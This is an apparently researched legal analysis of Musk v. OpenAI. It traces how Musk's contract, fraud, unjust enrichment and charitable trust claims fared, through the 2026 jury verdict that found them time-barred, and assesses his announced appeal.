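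As The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, pointed out, the judge was deciding only whether the claims were plausible, not whether a contract existed, so OpenAI's evidence about Musk's silence or the Tesla proposal could not yet count against him. She probably ruled differently on the two contract claims because she could judge the emails by reading them, while the meaning of four or five years of behavior depended on facts neither side had yet proved.

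Count III relied on the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a duty that the law adds to every contract and that forbids each side to deprive the other unfairly of the contract's benefits. The judge found that Musk was complaining of the same conduct as in Count II, and let him try again if he could identify something different. His lawyers added that OpenAI had defined the "independence" of its board members too narrowly and had hidden its commercial activity behind a complicated corporate structure. They also repeated every breach from Count I, in case the court decided that those acts had not broken the contract. By October 2025, OpenAI was listing the claim among those the judge had dismissed.

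Count V, by contrast, depended on Count II surviving. Musk alleged that Microsoft had used its position as OpenAI's main funder and exclusive supplier of computing power to make OpenAI break its contract with him. This interference claim required a contract, so the judge relied on her ruling that Musk had adequately alleged one. She dismissed the claim against OpenAI's own for-profit companies, because under California law an agent cannot interfere with its principal's contract, but kept it against Microsoft. Musk's evidence that Microsoft knew of a contract was weak. His lawyers pointed to OpenAI's name and to papers describing its charitable purpose, from which Microsoft would have learned that OpenAI was a charity, but not that it had made a bargain with one donor.

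### How the contract claim ended

No court decided whether the implied contract existed, because Musk gave up the claim. In May 2025 the judge told him that, soon after the exchange of evidence closed, he must choose between "a quasi-contract or unjust enrichment claim". The instruction was puzzling because she had treated those as two names for the same claim. A later order required him to make a further choice between claims he could not pursue together. On 9 October 2025 Musk filed a notice choosing unjust enrichment over the implied contract. The two conflict because unjust enrichment generally applies only where no valid contract covers the matter.

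OpenAI filed its motion for summary judgment eight days later and used his choice against him. Its lawyers wrote that Musk had "jettisoned his lead contract claim entirely" after offering "no facts, only evasion" when questioned under oath. The testimony behind that charge is redacted in the public version of the motion. Quoting the judge's election order, they said he had abandoned his "allegations that a contract existed between the parties".

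Neither the motion nor the judge's later account gives Musk's reason for dropping the contract claim, so any explanation is inference. The simplest is that unjust enrichment was easier to prove, since he would not have to show a bargain with definite terms. Dropping the contract claim also helped his fraud claim. OpenAI had been arguing that California law barred him from suing for fraud over what was really a broken contract, and it left that argument out of its motion because he no longer alleged one. The deadline for suing probably did not influence him, because the same two-year limit applies to unwritten contracts and to quasi-contract. By dropping the claim, he gave up the chance of an order making OpenAI perform the contract.

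The interference claim ended with a ruling on 15 January 2026. Microsoft had argued in a footnote that the claim could not proceed without the contract claim, and Musk's side conceded this at the hearing, so the judge never had to decide whether Microsoft had known of a contract. In the same ruling, she described Musk's unjust enrichment claim as based on allegations that he and the OpenAI defendants "had an implied agreement" and that the defendants had not kept to its terms. The alleged agreement was therefore still part of the case, although Musk could no longer sue for breach of it.

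Musk's testimony further weakened the idea of a bargain. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026) reports that on 30 April 2026, under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt, he acknowledged there was no contract on the terms of his donation. He may have meant only that nobody signed one, and an implied contract does not need a signature. But he went on to say he had relied on OpenAI's charter and on what he took its mission to be. "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit," he told the court. "What more do you need to know?"

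## How the same promises were argued without a contract, and the 2026 verdict

By the time Musk testified, his main remaining claim was that his donations had created a charitable trust and that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had broken its terms. He could therefore admit that no contract governed his donation and still hope to win. He said he had given the money on the terms that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and that it would be open source. His lawyers had pleaded the same two terms as promises in 2024.

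A contract claim depended on what Altman had promised in exchange for Musk's help. To find a charitable trust, a California court looks for property for the trust to hold, a charitable purpose, and a sign that the giver meant to create one. Musk therefore did not need to prove a bargain, and his own statements about his money mattered more than Altman's replies.

### The injunction ruling of March 2025

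The trust claim had its first test while the contract claims were still in the case. Musk, Zilis and xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would hold until trial. Part of it would have stopped OpenAI, Inc. from becoming a for-profit or transferring important assets. Fortune (2025) reported that at a hearing in February 2025, Gonzalez Rogers asked why Musk had put in tens of millions of dollars without a written contract. Toberoff answered that Musk's relationship with Altman had been "built on trust", and the judge said it was a lot of money to invest "on a handshake".

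She refused the injunction on 4 March. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) reviews Musk's evidence that his donations depended on OpenAI remaining a nonprofit. The evidence consisted of seven emails or exchanges from 2015 to 2017 and some of his posts on X from 2023 and 2024. Apart from the emails, she wrote, "no contract or gifting document with terms and conditions exists."

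Most of the emails are poor evidence that Musk made his donations conditional. In March 2016 he answered "Sounds good" when Brockman described the laboratory's altruistic aims. A month later he wrote that no one company or person should control AI, adding, "That is why we created OpenAI." He and the other founders shared a purpose, but a donor can share a charity's purpose without making his gift depend on it. Only his ultimatum of September 2017 tied money to nonprofit status, and he did not tie it to open source in any of the passages the judge set out. She also described Altman's June 2015 email as a plan to make OpenAI a nonprofit, but Altman had written "foundation".

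She called it "debatable" whether these writings amounted to a contract or a charitable trust. OpenAI had argued that there was no evidence it sought the donations with such commitments attached. She disagreed, because Altman and Brockman had reassured Musk about their motives when he seemed upset, and she found the emails "highly suggestive". But there was also evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself. She concluded that the claim was a "toss-up", and later in the order used the same word for whether a trust existed. That was not enough for an injunction, which normally requires a plaintiff to show that he is likely to win.

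Musk did better on the other parts of the test. The judge wrote that if there was a trust, protecting it would serve the public, and spending tax-subsidized donations on a charity's conversion into a business would do irreparable harm. But she thought his $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI's assets, made that February, undermined his claim of harm. She offered an early trial in autumn 2025 on the trust claim and perhaps the related contract claims. The trial began in April 2026, without the contract claims.

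She also noted that California courts prefer to read a gift as a trust rather than as a conditional gift. Someone who makes a conditional gift can get it back if the condition fails, but only if the document expressly provides for it. Musk had no such document, so the trust was his better argument.

### Whether Musk's gift carried terms

OpenAI next asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial. Gonzalez Rogers denied the request on 15 January 2026, in an order that FindLaw reproduces.

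OpenAI's lawyers argued first that a donor cannot sue to enforce a charitable trust. Much the same obstacle had made a contract attractive to Musk in 2024. The 1959 edition of the Restatement of Trusts, a summary of the law that American courts often follow, did not allow the person who set up a charitable trust to sue to enforce it. The current edition does, and the judge held that California courts follow it. She also relied on a 2005 California case in which a donor had funded a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA. The university gave the post to someone the donor considered unqualified, and the court let the donor sue. Musk could therefore sue as a donor, without a contract and without waiting for the attorney general.

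OpenAI also argued that Musk had cut his ties to the money by giving it through intermediaries. It relied on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, a 2022 federal appeals ruling against a donor who objected to the fees on his donor-advised fund. Like Pinkert, OpenAI said, Musk had given up ownership and control in return for a tax deduction. The judge thought the cases were different because Pinkert had sued his fund over its fees, whereas Musk was suing the charity that ultimately received the money and had used his right to advise the funds where to send it. As evidence that the funds followed Musk's advice, she cited the deposition of Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office. She wrote that if using an intermediary cut a donor's ties, a large share of charitable trusts would become harder to enforce.

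This ruling settled only whether Musk could bring the claim. He had given to the funds on unconditional terms, so he still had to prove that he had made his conditions known some other way.

OpenAI's remaining argument was that Musk had attached no conditions to his gifts. It said he had only supported its mission, and a gift to a charity for its general purposes does not create a trust. Musk replied that he had given on his two terms, and the judge cited his deposition as evidence of them. She found a genuine dispute about whether he had attached them. On a motion like this she had to read the evidence in his favor, so she did not have to decide whether she believed him.

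The judge did side with Musk on a point of law. OpenAI had argued that a donor must add something to the charity's existing mission. She disagreed, citing a gift to a hospital "to support medical research", which creates a trust even though the hospital already does such research. Musk's terms could likewise match what OpenAI already was. This saved his claim, whose terms nearly repeated the certificate of incorporation, but it also made the claim harder to prove, because a donor who gives because he likes a charity's mission may behave exactly like one who requires the charity to keep to it. Musk had put the nonprofit condition in writing once, in 2017, after he had given most of the money. The evidence for an open-source condition was weaker.

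### Unjust enrichment and the abandoned fraud claims

The unjust enrichment claim still rested on an alleged implied agreement. OpenAI argued that Musk could not seek repayment for the same conduct he was calling fraud. In January the judge treated the two claims as separate, because the fraud claim concerned statements that OpenAI's leaders had made to Musk, and the unjust enrichment claim concerned an agreement they had allegedly not kept.

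Describing the claim this way gave Musk less time to file it. A claim of this kind based on fraud would have had a three-year deadline, but his lawyers conceded that theirs was based on quasi-contract, which gave them two years. The judge also dismissed his unjust enrichment claim against Microsoft because he had not shown that Microsoft received any benefit directly from him.

The fraud claims drew attention mainly because of Brockman's private notes, which OpenAI had to hand over before trial. In September 2017 he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" On 6 November, after he and Altman had reassured Musk, he concluded that "we truly want the b-corp" (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). He wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He added that "it'd be wrong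 to steal the non-profit from him [Musk]."

Gonzalez Rogers thought a jury could read the notes as evidence that Brockman meant to deceive Musk. They are weaker evidence of an agreement. Brockman told himself that he could not say he was committed, so he probably did not believe he had already made a binding commitment, though he may have been planning to hide his doubts. The line about stealing the nonprofit supports Musk more, because Brockman seems to have thought that Musk had some moral claim to it. But he wrote that line almost two years after the founding, about converting the nonprofit, and did not mention open source.

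According to AI Law Wiki, Musk dropped the fraud claims on 24 and 25 April 2026, days before the trial. His deposition may have been one reason. He had testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was "being swindled", which made it harder to show that he relied on what Altman and Brockman told him afterwards. OpenAI could also use the testimony against the claims he kept, by arguing that he should have sued sooner.

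### What the jury heard about conditions

The trial ran for about three weeks, with 11 days of testimony from more than 20 witnesses. Gonzalez Rogers told the nine jurors that a gift to a charity creates a trust if it is for specific purposes, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. According to Piedmont Exedra's *In the hands of humans* (2026), her example was a gift to a hospital for research on a particular disease. This example is narrower than the one in her January order, "medical research", and may have suited OpenAI better.

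Musk's side said his $38 million was for the safe, open-source development of AI, to benefit humanity and not to enrich anyone. OpenAI said the money was for general support, and the same documents fit both descriptions. Musk testified that he had relied on OpenAI's charter and mission, which was compatible with a trust but also close to OpenAI's account of general support.

In her closing argument, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that no testimony or evidence showed that Musk had restricted his donations or that OpenAI's leaders had committed to keeping it a nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. She overstated the second point, since Altman and Brockman had both told Musk or his adviser in 2017 that they wanted to continue with the nonprofit, though it was disputed whether that amounted to a commitment. She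 also argued that Musk had himself joined in many talks about a for-profit subsidiary before he left the board.

Molo spent much of his closing argument on Altman's honesty, telling jurors that the defendants could not win unless the jury believed Altman. Doubts about his honesty could weaken his account of the founding, but they could not establish a condition that Musk had never stated.

Musk claimed that Microsoft had aided the breach of trust. Microsoft said it had checked before investing and had found no special conditions on Musk's money. Musk's best evidence against Microsoft was a March 2018 email from Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer. After reading OpenAI's commercial plans, Scott wondered whether the big donors knew about them, and doubted that they had funded an "open effort" so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". The email suggests that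 an outsider understood what donors expected, but Scott was guessing at their views and did not mention any condition.

### Counting back from August 2024

The jury first had to decide whether Musk had sued in time. A claim was too late if he knew or should have known before its cut-off date that he could bring it. Piedmont Exedra's report of the jury instructions gives the limitation periods below, and the cut-off dates follow from when he sued each defendant.

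| Claim | Against | Date sued | Time limit | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Altman, Brockman, OpenAI | 5 August 2024 | Three years | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | Altman, Brockman, OpenAI | 5 August 2024 | Two years | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding a breach of trust | Microsoft | 14 November 2024 | Three years | 14 November 2021 |

The state suit of February 2024 did not pause the limitations period. If the jury could have counted from that filing, the cut-off dates would have been about five months earlier. This would probably not have saved Musk's claims, because much of OpenAI's evidence about what he knew came from 2017 to 2020.

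Musk said he did not discover the breach until much later. His lawyers pointed to January 2023, when Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion, and Molo called that deal a "horse of a different color". In its account of the verdict, FindLaw reports that Musk dated the discovery to 2022, when he concluded that OpenAI was operating as a for-profit business worth $20 billion. Both claims could have been filed in time if he discovered the breach in January 2023, or in 2022 after 5 August.

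For this argument to hold, Musk had to say that OpenAI's earlier deals with Microsoft, in 2019 and 2021, had not bothered him. Microsoft had invested $3 billion by then. The 2019 agreement also gave it an exclusive license to sell one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which OpenAI could not make that model open source. Musk may not have known that detail. But in September 2020, after reading that Microsoft had an exclusive license to GPT-3, he wrote publicly that this seemed "like the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". If openness was a term of his gift, he had described its breach almost a year before the earliest cut-off. Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, brought up the post repeatedly.

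OpenAI's position was also awkward, because it told the jury both that Musk had known of his claims for years and that he had never had any. The law allows a defendant to argue both. In January the judge had found the evidence on timing too evenly disputed to decide without a trial.

### The verdict of 18 May 2026

The jurors deliberated for less than two hours. Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* reported that all nine agreed both claims against OpenAI and its leaders were filed too late. The claim against Microsoft also failed because it depended on the trust claim.

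The verdict form had eight questions, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026). Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* reports that the jurors answered "yes" to question 1, which asked whether the trust claim was brought too late, and to question 3, which asked the same about the unjust enrichment claim. Following the form's instructions, they then skipped the other questions, so they did not consider whether Musk had proved his claims, or OpenAI's further defenses that he had delayed unreasonably and had behaved badly himself.

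The jury was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers was free to disagree with it. She adopted its finding the same day and dismissed the claims. "I think there's a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding," she said, as WNYC reported.

No contract claim went to this jury. Its finding that Musk had waited too long did not imply that he had ever had a good claim, because the jurors could reach it without deciding whether his donations created a trust or whether anyone had made or broken a promise to him.

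Some press accounts are imprecise about the claims and the verdict. Deseret News (2026) said the suit was over a breach of OpenAI's "founding contract", a claim Musk had lost or given up by October 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* set out the defense argument that his donations were not specific enough to create a trust, then reported that the jury "agreed with OpenAI", though the jurors never reached that argument. FindLaw reported that the jury concluded Musk was aware before 2021 that OpenAI was no longer a nonprofit. The jurors only had to find that he knew or should have known of a claim by the cut-off dates, and the original nonprofit still exists as the OpenAI Foundation. The headline of the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) is more accurate.

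### The appeal Musk announced

On the day of the verdict, Musk said that he had lost on a "calendar technicality" and would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Despite its headline, The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reported this announcement rather than a filed appeal. In the statement, quoted in Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he warned of "a precedent to loot charities" and did not mention a contract.

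An appeal against the verdict would be difficult. Appeals courts rarely overturn a trial judge's findings of fact, and the date when Musk knew or should have known of his claims is largely a question of fact. He would have a better chance if he could show a legal error, such as in how the judge explained the deadlines to the jury. He might also have to wait, because a party in federal court normally cannot appeal until the judge has decided every claim, unless the judge enters a separate judgment on the finished ones. In January 2026 the case still included a second group of claims, among them his side's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims.

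Musk could revive the express-contract claim in such an appeal. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed it as a matter of law, appeals judges review such rulings afresh, and Musk's lawyers had preserved the claim. The jury's finding would not automatically defeat it, because the four-year limit for written contracts would put the cut-off at 5 August 2020, a month before Musk complained about the GPT-3 license. He would still have to persuade the appeals court that the founders' emails could form a contract. The implied-contract claim would be much harder to revive, because he gave it up himself.
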